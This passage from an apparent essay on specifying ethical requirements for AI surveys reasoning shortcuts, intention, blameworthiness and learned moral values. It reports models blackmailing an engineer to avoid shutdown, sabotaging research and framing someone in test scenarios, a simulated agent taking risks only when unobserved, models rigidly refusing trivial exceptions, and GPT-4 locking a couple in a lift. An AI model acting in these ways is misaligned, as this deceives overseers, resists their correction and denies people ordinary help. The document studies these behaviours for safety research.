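Andolfi and Giunchiglia's remedy uses prototypes. The network maps each image to a point in a space, and the average position of a few labelled examples becomes the prototype for a concept. The system classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype, so training has to satisfy the rules while keeping similar images together. They tested this on DeepProbLog, a system that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. With one labelled image per digit, adding prototypes raised its concept score from 0.04 to 0.96. On a task with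 coloured shapes, the score rose from 0.25 to 0.94, but it was only 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example and 0.42 when two had none.

Real driving images were much harder. After the researchers labelled 126 images with 21 concepts each, the score rose from 0.08 to 0.16, with a reported spread of 0.13 to 0.15. The network merged fewer concepts, but it was still too unreliable to detect pedestrians in an ambulance's path. The gap between the results on digits and on driving images is a good reason to be cautious about remedies tested mainly on simple pictures.

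Engineers can also train the network on several tasks at once. Marconato and colleagues suggest combining addition with multiplication. A sum of 9 and a product of 20 leave only 4 and 5 as the digits, although the network might still swap them. Training on ordinary and emergency driving together would teach the network to distinguish pedestrians from red lights, because in an emergency only pedestrians stop the ambulance. The emergency exception, which exposed the shortcut, can therefore help remove it if engineers think of the exception before training.

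Another approach is to accept that the labels may not determine a concept and have the system report its uncertainty. BEARS, a method from 2024, trains several networks that all give the right answers but are encouraged to differ in their concepts. If one outputs "pedestrian" where another outputs "red light", the training data haven't determined which is right. Agreement is weaker evidence that a concept is correct, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

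*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) notes that the common simplification of treating concepts as independent prevents a single network from expressing doubt about which concept is the reason for a decision. Suppose it is clear that a car must stop, but not whether the reason is a pedestrian or a red light. If the network gives each an independent probability of 0.5, its probabilities imply a 25% chance that neither is present, in which case the car would go under the rule. Training penalises that, so the network learns to give one of the two a probability near 1 without evidence for preferring it. Methods that represent the concepts jointly can avoid this.

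Engineers can use reported doubt to decide which labels to collect, although reporting doubt doesn't itself ground the concept. Takemura and colleagues analyse a method that repeatedly requests the label on which the remaining valid mappings disagree most. In their example with four outputs, two labels were enough to rule out all seven shortcuts. An ambulance could also act on the doubt directly by stopping whenever it can't tell a pedestrian from a red light.

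### Consent, distress and disputed labels

Moral predicates can have shortcuts of the same form. Suppose a care robot that washes residents has the rule

pause ↔ (refuses ∨ distressed)

and engineers train its network on videos labelled with the moments when experienced carers paused. The network might output "distressed" for both refusal and distress, and the robot would still pause at the right times. The care home then adds an exception: the robot may finish cleaning a wound despite the resident's distress, since cleaning often hurts, but only if the resident hasn't refused. A resident calmly says "no, leave it". The network outputs "distressed" and not "refuses", so the robot carries on.

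Strict prohibitions make this worse, for the same reason that zero caused problems in Xu's multiplication tasks. If the robot must always pause when a resident refuses, the network's output for distress has no effect in those cases, and the carers' decisions provide no information about whether the resident was also distressed.

Labels for refusal and distress would help, but people have to agree on them. People rarely disagree about whether a clear photograph contains a red light, but they might disagree about whether a resident with dementia consents by lifting an arm when the robot asks to wash it. One labeller might record consent, while another thinks the resident is lifting the arm out of habit, without agreeing. They may know the same facts about the resident and differ only about how much understanding consent requires.

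Prototypes represent such a concept poorly. They work when examples resemble one another, and Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that meaningful prototypes are hard to define for concepts without a clear visual form. Two residents lifting an arm can look identical even if only one understood the question. "Distress" is somewhat easier, since crying and grimacing are good evidence of it, but some people in severe pain show very little sign of it.

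A wrong output for "consent" or "distress" can therefore have three different sources:

| Source of error | Do well-informed labellers agree? | How it shows up | Can better labelling cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception error | Yes | The network gets some cases wrong, often with wrong decisions as a result | Largely, if the sensors capture the relevant difference |
| Reasoning shortcut | Yes | Decisions are right, but the concepts don't match people's labels | Often, if people label enough of the concepts and not only the decisions |
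| Disagreement about the concept | No | Labellers give different answers even when they know the same facts | No, because someone has to choose a meaning first |

Engineers can investigate why labellers disagree by giving them more information. If two labellers disagree about a silent video but agree once they hear the sound, the robot probably needs a microphone. If they still disagree after reading the resident's medical notes and talking to the family, the dispute is more likely to be about the concept.

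The theory of shortcuts offers little help with this kind of disagreement, because it assumes that a correct answer exists. Takemura and colleagues compare every mapping with an intended one, and most of Marconato and colleagues' results assume that each input has one true set of concepts. If people mean different things by "consent", there are several intended mappings. Their methods could still show whether the rules and labels determine any one of those meanings, but not which one the robot should use.

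Collecting more labels only measures the disagreement more precisely. If 60 out of 100 labellers see consent in the raised arm, training on the majority's answer turns a split opinion into a definite "yes". Training the network to output 0.6 instead would still require someone to choose a threshold, as with the crowded pavement. A majority of paid labellers has no obvious authority to decide what counts as consent for a resident with dementia.

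Engineers can sometimes avoid the learned predicate, for example by replacing consents(resident) with recorded_consent(resident), which is true if a nurse has entered the resident's agreement in the care record that day. A program can check this without a neural network, so neither a shortcut nor a camera error can affect it. But the formula no longer quite matches the requirement, because the resident may have agreed under pressure or changed their mind since.

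## Requirements about reasons, attitudes and acceptance

Suppose engineers solved every grounding problem, so that a care home's software could always correctly identify who was in pain and who had agreed to treatment. At night, the home's two automatic medicine dispensers give residents in pain a drug that relieves pain and causes sleep. The first dispenser's software aims to relieve pain, while the second's aims to keep residents asleep because sleeping residents don't call for staff. On most nights the two give the same doses at the same times, but many people would say that only the first treats residents with respect.

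Many ethical requirements concern why someone acts, or the attitude behind the act. An apology should come from regret, and a judge who shortens a sentence out of mercy should do so because of the prisoner's circumstances and not to get home early. The argument that such requirements resist formal specification has three steps:

1. A rule that checks only behaviour gives the same verdict on any two systems that behave identically.
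2. One of two such systems can meet a requirement about reasons or attitudes while the other breaks it.
3. No rule that checks only behaviour therefore captures such a requirement.

"Behave identically" could mean behaving the same way in every situation observed so far, or in every situation that could arise. The dispensers behave identically only in the first sense. If a nurse had already given a resident an ordinary painkiller, the first dispenser would withhold the drug and the second would still give it. A rule about behaviour could distinguish between them if it covered that case.

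### What a clean test record can establish

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a result about systems that match only where someone is looking. The paper calls a full account of how a system would behave in every possible interaction a hypothesis. Two hypotheses are normatively indistinguishable if they give the same probabilities for everything an evaluator can observe. The theorem makes three assumptions:

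- The evaluator observes behaviour only in a finite set of interaction histories.
- The possible hypotheses include some in which behaviour may depend on a signal correlated with the evaluation, such as the wording of test prompts.
- Two different hypotheses produce the same behaviour in all the evaluated histories and different behaviour in others.

The evaluator therefore cannot determine which of those two hypotheses is true from any behavioural test limited to those histories. The probability of a history depends on the evaluator's inputs and the system's responses, and these are the same under the two hypotheses, so every possible set of test results is equally likely under either.

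Santos-Grueiro presents this as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility result. The limit follows almost entirely from the third assumption, which already states that the two hypotheses match throughout the test. The second helps explain why such pairs might exist in practice. In a simulation, one program always avoided lava, while another took a safe path where it detected guardrails and a risky shortcut elsewhere. With guardrails always present, as in the test, they failed in 0.009% and 0.008% of runs, respectively. With guardrails present only half the time, they failed in 0.024% and 48.381%.

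The theorem shows that good behaviour in a test is weak evidence about a system's reasons, which people often infer from behaviour. It doesn't show that reasons are especially hard to specify, because "Stay out of the lava" is a plain requirement about behaviour. Santos-Grueiro also proves that the less information a system has about whether it is in a test, the less its behaviour can differ between testing and ordinary use. Engineers can therefore learn more from tests that closely resemble ordinary use.

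Researchers can also vary an agent's incentives. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) proposes checking whether an agent keeps helping another when the incentives against helping grow stronger. It also proposes repeating the experiment with a morally irrelevant behaviour, because an agent that never adapts to such incentives would otherwise look principled. Without that comparison, the paper draws no conclusion about the moral cognition of its trained agents.

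Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, want similar tests for virtues, which they treat as habits that last when incentives or partners change. They object that rules and shields can guarantee compliance without building such habits. Their proposal is still a hybrid. A guard enforces fixed constraints, and then a learned component chooses between a policy trained for virtue and one trained for good outcomes. But a habit can last without a good reason behind it. The second dispenser, for example, might keep sedating people even if its incentives changed.

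### Intention and blame in causal models

Formal rules can cover intentions as well as behaviour. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) defines intention using causal models like those in the definition of harm. It adds a probability distribution for the agent's beliefs about the world, a utility function for its preferences, and a reference set of alternative actions. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed, some alternative action would be at least as good for the agent as the one it took. If the agent has several aims, the definition applies this test to a set of outcomes guaranteed together, with no unnecessary outcomes in the set.

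For the dispensers, the causal model has two equations, pain_relieved = dose and asleep = dose. Suppose each dispenser assigns 10 to its own aim, 0 to the other effect and −1 to using up a dose:

| Option | First dispenser's utility | Second dispenser's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Give the dose | 9 | 9 |
| Withhold it, with pain relief guaranteed | 10 | 0 |
| Withhold it, with sleep guaranteed | 0 | 10 |

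Once pain relief is guaranteed, the first dispenser does better by withholding the dose, so it intended to relieve pain. Guaranteeing sleep would not change its choice, so sleep is a side effect. The results are reversed for the second dispenser. The definition therefore separates two systems that gave identical doses, without using a predicate called "respectful".

Blameworthiness has its own formula. Let δ be how much more likely the action makes a bad outcome than an alternative would, and let k be the extra cost of that alternative to the agent, or 0 if there is none. The degree of blameworthiness relative to that alternative is

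δ × (N − k)/N

where N is a number larger than any of the costs. The overall degree is the highest value for any alternative. If a resident has a 10% chance of falling after a dose and a 2% chance without one, δ is 0.08. With k = 5 and N = 20, the degree is 0.06. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective. This formula leaves out intention, so with equal costs both dispensers are equally blameworthy for a fall.

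Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would sometimes judge an agent by the probabilities it should have had instead of its own, as with a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug. Someone therefore has to decide what a reasonable agent would believe, which is close to the problem of defining due care.

As with harm, the choice of variables affects what counts as intended. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the man being hit and the man dying, the person who diverts the trolley counts as intending to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, that person counts as intending his death. A manufacturer could therefore choose variables that make a system's intentions look better than they are.

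### Finding the utilities inside a trained model

Engineers can read any utilities they wrote into a rule component. In a learned component, they would have to recover how the network represents causes and what its goals are. The training reward is an unreliable guide to those goals. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a program that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the program learned to go to the end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the program still went to the end instead of to the coin.

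Ward and colleagues also correct a fault in the earlier definition, which could imply that an agent intended something it had no power to influence. They offer a behavioural test that doesn't require access to the network. The tester guarantees an outcome, and if the system then changes its behaviour, it intended that outcome (the full definition again excludes unnecessary outcomes). When researchers placed the coin in front of the game-playing program, it still went to the end of the level, so it didn't intend to get the coin. A tester could similarly guarantee pain relief and see which dispenser still gave the drug.

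The behavioural test provably agrees with the definition based on beliefs and utilities if the system chooses the best policy under every possible intervention and changes policy only for a strictly better one. Real systems seldom meet that standard. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, GPT-4 refused because the extra sentence made the request look dangerous.

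Some hybrid designs represent reasons explicitly. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) builds a shield from Horty's default rules, so that morally relevant facts about a situation determine which actions the learned policy may take. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) develops the approach for agents that infer their obligations from such reasons. An inspector can see which reason made an action permissible or obligatory. But if the shield permits several actions, the policy chooses among them based on its training. For example, a shield might permit a sedating drug because a resident is in pain, while the policy selects it over an ordinary painkiller because sleeping residents led to more reward in training.

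### Duties without a schedule

Kant distinguished perfect duties, which people must always fulfil, from imperfect ones. *The role of ethical consumption in promoting democratic sustainability* (2025) describes imperfect duties, such as charity, as leaving people free to decide how, when and to what extent to fulfil them. A formal model can include a perfect duty as a constraint, but an imperfect duty is harder to include because a single refusal to help doesn't necessarily violate it, while never helping anyone does.

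Suppose a care robot has a duty to help residents with small things, such as finding their glasses. Engineers could require three favours per resident per day, which software can count. A robot following that rule might refuse a fourth request from someone having a bad day, or wake a resident who needed nothing just before midnight to complete the third favour. Changing the number wouldn't solve this. For Kant, the duty is to make other people's happiness one of one's own aims, so it matters why someone declines to help. A quota sets only the amount of help. It can still be useful as a minimum, since residents can rely on it and complain if the robot falls short.

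Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, formalise Kant's principle that no one may be treated merely as a means. In their causal models, an action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals benefits that person and none harms them. An action is permissible if everyone it uses as a means is also treated as an end. To cover the wider duties, they add a condition that the agent should maximise the number of people it treats as ends. This removes the freedom that made the duty imperfect, because the agent would always have to choose whatever benefited the most people. They also report that their method cannot handle one of Kant's own cases satisfactorily. The modeller has to list the goals of each action, so the method faces the same difficulty with trained networks as the definition of intention.

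### Discretion and mercy

Law enforcement also leaves room for judgement. Hartzog and colleagues argue that legislators wrote many laws assuming that officers would enforce them only some of the time and with some leniency. In their speeding experiment, an automated system could have issued over 500 tickets for one journey, on a route with at most two police cars on any day. They also argue that programmers remove empathy from enforcement when they make it predictable.

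They don't propose banning automation, but if a government automates one stage of enforcement, they want it to preserve human judgement and some inefficiency at another. In Modesto, California, a police officer reviewed about 40 possible red-light violations from a camera system each morning and rejected roughly 20% of them. This is better evidence of error-checking than of mercy, since the officer's reasons included blurred photographs and vehicles blocking the view. But the officer also dismissed some cases that were "just real close".

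The main objection is that discretion allows bias. Hartzog and colleagues cite the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, who points out that police often use traffic stops as a pretext to look for other crimes, and that repeatedly singling people out by race alienates whole communities. Automated tickets would make many of those stops unnecessary.

A city could get some of both benefits by letting cameras detect violations and giving officers only the power to cancel tickets. But the officer in Modesto had to compare each driver's photograph with licence records, so bias could affect cancellations too. The city could have one person identify the driver and another decide on leniency without seeing the photograph. Software could also compare cancellation rates between groups, although a difference alone would not show which decisions were unfair.

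Mercy is harder to specify than leniency. A program could cancel one ticket in twenty at random, but its choices would have nothing to do with anyone's circumstances. If it cancelled every ticket for a driver rushing to a dying parent, such drivers would be entitled to cancellation, and someone who is entitled to be let off doesn't need mercy. This may well be better for the drivers. A specification can turn the familiar cases for mercy into rights, but someone must still be free to respond to the cases it leaves out.

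### Decisions that people can accept

Some requirements depend on the attitude of the person affected. Fox and Fortes Rey noted that a patient may reject a diagnosis even if the system followed every written procedure. Engineers can specify that the patient must receive an explanation and a chance to appeal. They can also record whether the patient accepts the result, but people sometimes accept decisions because they are tired, frightened or misled.

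Training a system to increase acceptance could make this worse. Ward and colleagues describe a recommendation program that earns the same reward for showing users what they like as for showing them something addictive, since they keep watching either way. A medical system rewarded for acceptance might similarly learn to reassure patients when it should inform them. A better requirement is that patients could reasonably accept the decision if they understood it. But whether they could reasonably accept it is a moral judgement that can't be read off a patient's signature.

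### Whose reasons count

Two systems might behave identically in every situation that could arise, including every test of intention. They could then differ only in how they work inside or in whether they feel anything. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, find it plausible that robots will lack many capacities that people need for moral decisions, such as empathy. If so, neither dispenser respects anyone, and the first only has a better aim. It would then be a mistake to require the first to act out of respect, because it is not the kind of thing that can.

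The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes and should therefore be able to respond appropriately when people blame them. Engineers could specify much of this, for example by requiring a robot to stop, record the complaint and change its behaviour. But a robot could do all that without feeling guilt or deserving blame.

The care home's managers can have attitudes. If they chose the second dispenser to avoid hiring night staff, they treated the residents disrespectfully, whatever is true of the machine. Many requirements could be divided this way, so that the machine must give the right doses and people must have decent reasons for using it. This division is sensible for present systems, but someone still has to look into the managers' reasons, which a log of doses doesn't contain.

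It may also be hard to say which people are to blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a fishing community that exhausts its stocks. Each person who expected the others to overfish anyway has a low degree of blameworthiness, because fishing less would probably have made no difference. The community, treated as a single agent, has a degree close to 1. The programmer who set the second dispenser's utilities, the manager who bought it and the nurses who left it switched on could each say that someone else would have done the same. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave how to divide a group's blame among its members to further research.

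## Whether purely learned systems escape these limits

Most people can tell a kind act from a cruel one, but hardly anyone could define either word. They learned the difference from examples, corrections and stories. If a purely learned system can similarly learn what "kind" or "careful" means from enough human judgements and writing, engineers don't need the formal definitions they have trouble writing.

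Language models give this argument some support. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* tested what four open models had learned about right and wrong from general text, before they were trained as assistants. An algorithm labelled claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" as true or false. It searched for the set of labels that the model could best predict from one another, with a penalty for contradictions. No person supplied the labels, yet for every model they matched human judgements in at least 81% of a sample of everyday cases. On a second benchmark, a small model called Mistral reached 96% on commonsense morality, but only 60% on judging which of two outcomes was more pleasant.

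Nobody had defined "wrong" for these models. But the second benchmark excluded ambiguous items and kept those on which labellers largely agreed. Mistral's score of 96% is therefore good evidence that it had learned the clear cases, but weak evidence about how it handles borderline ones.

### Eight billion numbers

A trained network is a formal object too. Llama-3.1-8B, another model in that study, consists of about eight billion numbers and exact instructions for combining them with an input. With random sampling turned off, the same input should always give the same output.

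A network shares some of the limits of a formula. Suppose a care home's network must answer yes or no when staff ask whether a resident has consented. Its answers divide all possible situations into two groups, just as a predicate does, including the situations that the word "consent" leaves open. A programmer makes the same kind of ruling by picking a threshold, but nobody chose the network's ruling or can look it up. A finite network also can't store endless unrelated exceptions, so if the exceptions to keeping a promise followed no pattern, it would get some of them wrong too. The case for learning depends on there being a pattern that a model can learn, even if it is too long or too strange to write down.

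Developers can train a system without writing a compact statement of the requirement that people can read and check. That helps anyone who can't produce such a statement, but it leaves them without a standard to compare the system against. A formal specification has to be separate from the system, since a network compared with itself always passes. Developers often use a second model as the standard and have it grade the first model's answers. But they can't read the second model to find out whether it has learned the right concept of consent, so they have to test it on cases and see whether they agree with its judgments.

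### Gluten-free bread

People also trust one another's moral judgement without reading a specification. Graff (2024), in *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, asks what this trust is based on and whether a machine could earn it. The machine would only have to do the right thing reliably, without being a full moral agent. Graff argues that this reliability requires moral sensitivity, a practical skill of noticing which features of a situation matter morally, and how.

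Like McDowell, Graff thinks fixed rules are too rigid for ethical decisions. Suppose a patient refuses his medicine and a care robot has to decide whether to tell his family. The answer depends on whether he can still decide for himself and how overbearing the family is. A rule could require the family to be "appropriately concerned", but people show concern through their tone of voice, how often they visit and many other things, which would need rules of their own.

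A model that learns from examples might notice such things, but Graff doubts that it would generalise as people do. Examples alone don't determine how to treat new cases, and people mostly agree because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life. They have similar bodies and natural reactions, and their upbringing has taught them what counts as a rebuke or an excuse. Networks lack both the biology and the upbringing. In Graff's example, a robot learns to stop a patient on a strict diet from buying food that contains gluten. A person would understand that the point is to prevent harm. The robot may have learned only to react to anything that looks like bread, so when gluten-free bread comes on sale, it stops the patient from buying that too.

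Graff accepts that a network could in principle do the right thing as often as a good person does, but objects that nobody could know this in advance. When people assess someone's moral competence, they listen to the person's reasons and watch how the person takes correction. They can judge a network only by its record, and a network with a good record can still make strange errors. For example, researchers have made image classifiers mistake a panda for a gibbon by altering the picture in ways that make no real difference to the human eye.

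Graff assumes that training supplies only labels or scores, such as "this act is wrong", and that nobody can explain a mistake to a network or ask it to imagine someone else's point of view. Both premises fit an image classifier much better than a current language model. Language models learn from writing in which people explain, blame, excuse and forgive, and users can point out a mistake in ordinary words. A robot that ran on such a model and could read the packet would almost certainly let the patient have the bread.

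This weakens the argument considerably but doesn't refute it. A model that has read about human life may still have gaps that nobody has thought to test. Corrections are also less likely to last. *The Specification Trap* points out that what a model picks up during a conversation does not change its parameters, so each new session starts from the same place. A carer who understands a correction will usually remember it the next day, but for a model, developers have to store the correction or retrain the model. A model's reasons are also weaker evidence than a person's, because a model can give fluent reasons that seem to have little influence on its decision.

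Graff addresses hybrids in a footnote, arguing that they are too rigid if rules constrain the learned part and unreliable if the learned part can overrule the rules. This argument is hasty, because the rules need not cover everything. A shield that enforces three prohibitions, for example, is rigid only about those and leaves everything else to the learned policy.

### One cent over the limit

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested whether language models make sensible exceptions to a stated policy. They wrote ten scenarios, each with six degrees of violation, and gave them to 303 people in the United States and 13 models. In one scenario, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has said not to pay more than $10, and the flour costs $10.01. Of the human participants, 92.3% would buy it, but the models almost always refused. In another, a driver at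 a red light sees that someone has fainted on the pavement ahead, and 83.3% of the participants would drive through to help.

People's answers also depended on the size of the violation. Most approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside a shop's delivery area, while 90.6% refused one 15 miles outside it. The models' answers seldom changed with the size of the violation. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of scenario and violation size, and less often than Google's Gemini models, the most flexible, in 48.

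These systems had no rule component, yet they behaved much like the rule-bound car that wouldn't make way for an ambulance. Their training data presumably included thousands of stories in which a sensible person bends a rule, but they didn't apply those examples once someone stated a policy. Asking them to reason from an ethical theory barely helped. When told to reason as a consequentialist, GPT-4o still refused to buy the flour because the friend might be upset about the budget. When told to reason about virtue, it refused because buying the flour would be a minor breach of integrity. It changed its reasons to suit the theory but kept the same decision, which supports Graff's doubt about relying on a machine's reasons.

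Further training on people's answers worked much better. DiSorbo and colleagues measured the average gap between a model's refusal rate and people's, in percentage points:

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the standard model | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| People's yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| People's answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Explanations from a different scenario | 23.6 | 15.8 |

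The last row matters most for the argument about learning, because a model that had seen explanations about groceries, for example, also came closer to people's decisions about other policies. The researchers checked for a simpler explanation and concluded that the models had not merely learned to refuse less often. So the models seem to have learned something general about exceptions that nobody had written down as a rule. It is less clear that explanations were the main cause. GPT-4o improved more with explanations than with bare answers, even though it saw only 50 explanations, but Gemini did slightly better with bare answers. The rows also don't all cover the same scenarios, so small differences between them mean little.

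The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more flexible. The study also measures agreement with American laypeople, who are not always right. Someone who sets a limit of $10 may want a machine to follow it exactly. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strictness can be better where an exception would have serious legal consequences.

### Fifty-six principles and five judges

Training a model on written principles requires something to interpret those principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using principles drawn at random from a list. A model then judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and developers use these judgements as rewards in further training. If the judging model counts hurt feelings as "harm", the trained model will tend to do so too.

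Interpretation can go badly wrong. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift and was told to obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let people come to harm. A couple who seemed unaware of a lockdown during a deadly epidemic asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety, then later released them on the grounds that keeping them there might do more harm than good.

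To measure how much interpretations vary, He and colleagues adapted 56 principles from the list Anthropic had published for its model Claude. Five open models judged whether answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each principle. For 20 of the 56, the judges failed to agree unanimously in more than half of the conversations. For two principles, about recognising a right to equality and about desiring only humanity's benefit, they failed to do so in more than 85%.

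These figures may overstate the disagreement, because a single dissenter breaks unanimity. If each of five judges independently departed from the usual verdict 13% of the time, they would fail to agree in half of all conversations. The wording of the principles probably added to the disagreement. Anthropic's originals ask which of two responses better supports, say, freedom and equality, but He and colleagues turned them into absolute requirements, such as that a response must support and encourage freedom. It is hard to know whether a correct answer about a spreadsheet meets that requirement. Still, the training method assumes that a principle gives a fairly definite signal, and for many of these principles the signal depended on the judge.

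Judges tended to agree more when they shared a method of interpretation. He and colleagues took the five principles with the most disagreement and told all five judges to use the same method, chosen from 12 based on those of American courts. One method reads the words narrowly, for example, while another follows the rule's broad purpose. Without an assigned method, disagreement was at or near its highest for all five principles. Many of the methods improved agreement on a principle against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the one about humanity's benefit. Even when a shared method makes judges more consistent, they can all be wrong in the same way, such as by reading a principle too broadly.

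Rewriting the principles had a larger effect, though He and colleagues tested this on a different set of five and with a single judge model, which applied each of the 12 methods in turn. If a share p of the readings finds that an answer complies, their measure of disagreement is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The disagreement score is 0 when all twelve readings agree, 1 when they split six to six, and about 0.41 when they split eleven to one. A second model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced disagreement. Average disagreement was between 0.27 and 0.41 for the original principles and between 0.02 and 0.10 for the new ones.

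Some of that agreement came from making the rules less demanding. One original principle required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the new version only forbids promoting or condoning them. A soup recipe clearly satisfies the new version, so the readings agree. A neutral answer to an officer who asks about harsh interrogation also satisfies it, though the original arguably required the model to object. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee what the rule's author intended. As with "crowded" and "dense traffic", someone has decided what the rule means, this time using a language model to draft the wording.

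Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, offer a way to find such problems in a text before anyone applies it. Each rater says whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits the case. The two answers combine into 1 for permitted, 0 for prohibited or 0.5 for unclear. If x is the average over all raters, the ambiguity of the policy in that case is

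4x(1 − x)

and the policy's score is the average over all cases. If 80% of raters think a policy permits a speech and the rest think it prohibits the speech, the result is 0.64. An even split gives 1, and so does a group in which every rater finds the policy unclear. The score can be divided into a part that comes from individual uncertainty and a part that comes from differences between raters. That division is useful because clearer wording may cure uncertainty, while confident raters who disagree may want different things from the policy.

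Dong and colleagues tried this on 20 university speech policies and 20 real campus controversies, with 30 people rating each policy. They also tried language models as raters, which would be much cheaper. The human and simulated rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order, so simulated raters are only a rough guide, and only in the one field tested. Asking a model directly to rate a policy's ambiguity worked worse. On examples designed to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, those ratings came out in nearly the reverse order.

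Dong and colleagues found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support in four online public consultations. This weakens one possible defense of loose principles, that vague wording lets people who disagree accept the same document. They also cite a 2026 study by Clifford and others in which different interpreters of the same list of principles agreed only 73% of the time.

### What training on reasons achieves

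Even when people agree on a principle, a model may not act on it. Hardly anyone would defend blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, yet several companies' models had sometimes done this in fictional test scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this behavior in Anthropic's Claude models. They used three tests that gave a model the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time, averaged across the tests.

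The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. They then produced new examples by prompting the assistant to think about its values, so that it tended to explain why it refused. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%. In a third dataset, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm, and the assistant, which faced no dilemma itself, gave thoughtful advice. This dataset worked as well as the largest set of temptation examples, though it had only about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate was 19%.

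These results fit McDowell's account of moral learning, in which talk about reasons accompanies the examples. However, the examples with reasons may also have been better in other ways, so the reasons may not account for the whole effect. The tests covered only plain wrongs, so they provide little evidence about unsettled terms or hard choices. Kutasov and colleagues also use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that the model shows to users. A model that has learned to refuse and to explain its refusal well may not refuse for the reason it gives.

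Good behaviour learned in training also does not automatically carry over to new situations. Training on cases similar to the tests nearly eliminated the bad behaviour in those tests, but did not reduce it in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

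Written guidance still leaves much to the model's judgement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's guidance a "formal framework for model behavior", but the guidance is in ordinary English, so what it requires in a new case depends on how the model interprets it. A model with good judgement and a few broad values might handle exceptions that a long list of rules would miss. But broad values leave more to interpretation, and the two principles that judges disputed most in He and colleagues' study were both broad.

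### Values that stop changing

*The Specification Trap* argues that learned and written values fail for the same reasons. Its argument has four main steps:

1. Records of what people choose don't settle what anyone ought to choose.
2. Some values have no common measure, so no consistent ranking represents them all.
3. A widely used system changes the world, so the terms in which people expressed its values stop fitting.
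4. The known remedy for each of these problems relies on something that another of them rules out.

In the fourth step, for example, developers might collect more data about people's choices, which helps only if the data reflect consistent values, or keep several objectives separate, which helps only if the objectives keep their meaning. The paper concludes that a specification falls into the trap when it stops changing in response to what it governs. This applies equally to a list of principles and to a network whose parameters stay fixed after training.

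The third step also involves open texture, but it is the most distinctive because the system itself produces the unforeseen case. Suppose developers train an assistant to get users' explicit approval before it does anything important. Users come to rely on it, and it becomes so good at winning their trust that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant still gets approval every time, but that approval is no longer good evidence of free consent.

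The paper is right that learning doesn't escape the problem. A network trained in March applies March's idea of consent until someone retrains it. The paper is less convincing when it dismisses retraining on the grounds that each update is as fixed as the last and that new data are still described in the old vocabulary. People who have met manipulative assistants can distinguish trust from free consent when they label new data, much as doctors learned to distinguish a beating heart from a living patient. Statutes are also fixed between amendments, and they often work tolerably well. The damage a fixed standard does depends on how fast new cases arrive and how quickly someone revises it. The paper partly accepts this, since it considers closed specifications adequate for many limited tools that people monitor.

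The paper's alternative is a system whose values keep forming through its dealings with people, though the paper leaves open whether anyone can build one. Such a system could learn bad values. For example, a medicine dispenser that kept adjusting its values to a care home might learn from the night staff's gratitude that sedating residents is kind. To recognise this as a change for the worse, someone would need a standard that had not changed along with the dispenser.

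### Limit by limit

Learning helps with some limits much more than with others:

| Limit | What learning changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Unsettled terms | A model can follow ordinary usage in clear cases without a definition | It still decides the open cases, and another model may decide them differently |
| Unlisted exceptions | A model can handle cases that nobody listed | Nobody knows in advance which exceptions it will miss, and it may apply a stated rule too strictly |
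| Conflicting requirements | Nobody has to write down weights or a ranking | The conflicts remain, and the model's priorities are hidden in its parameters |
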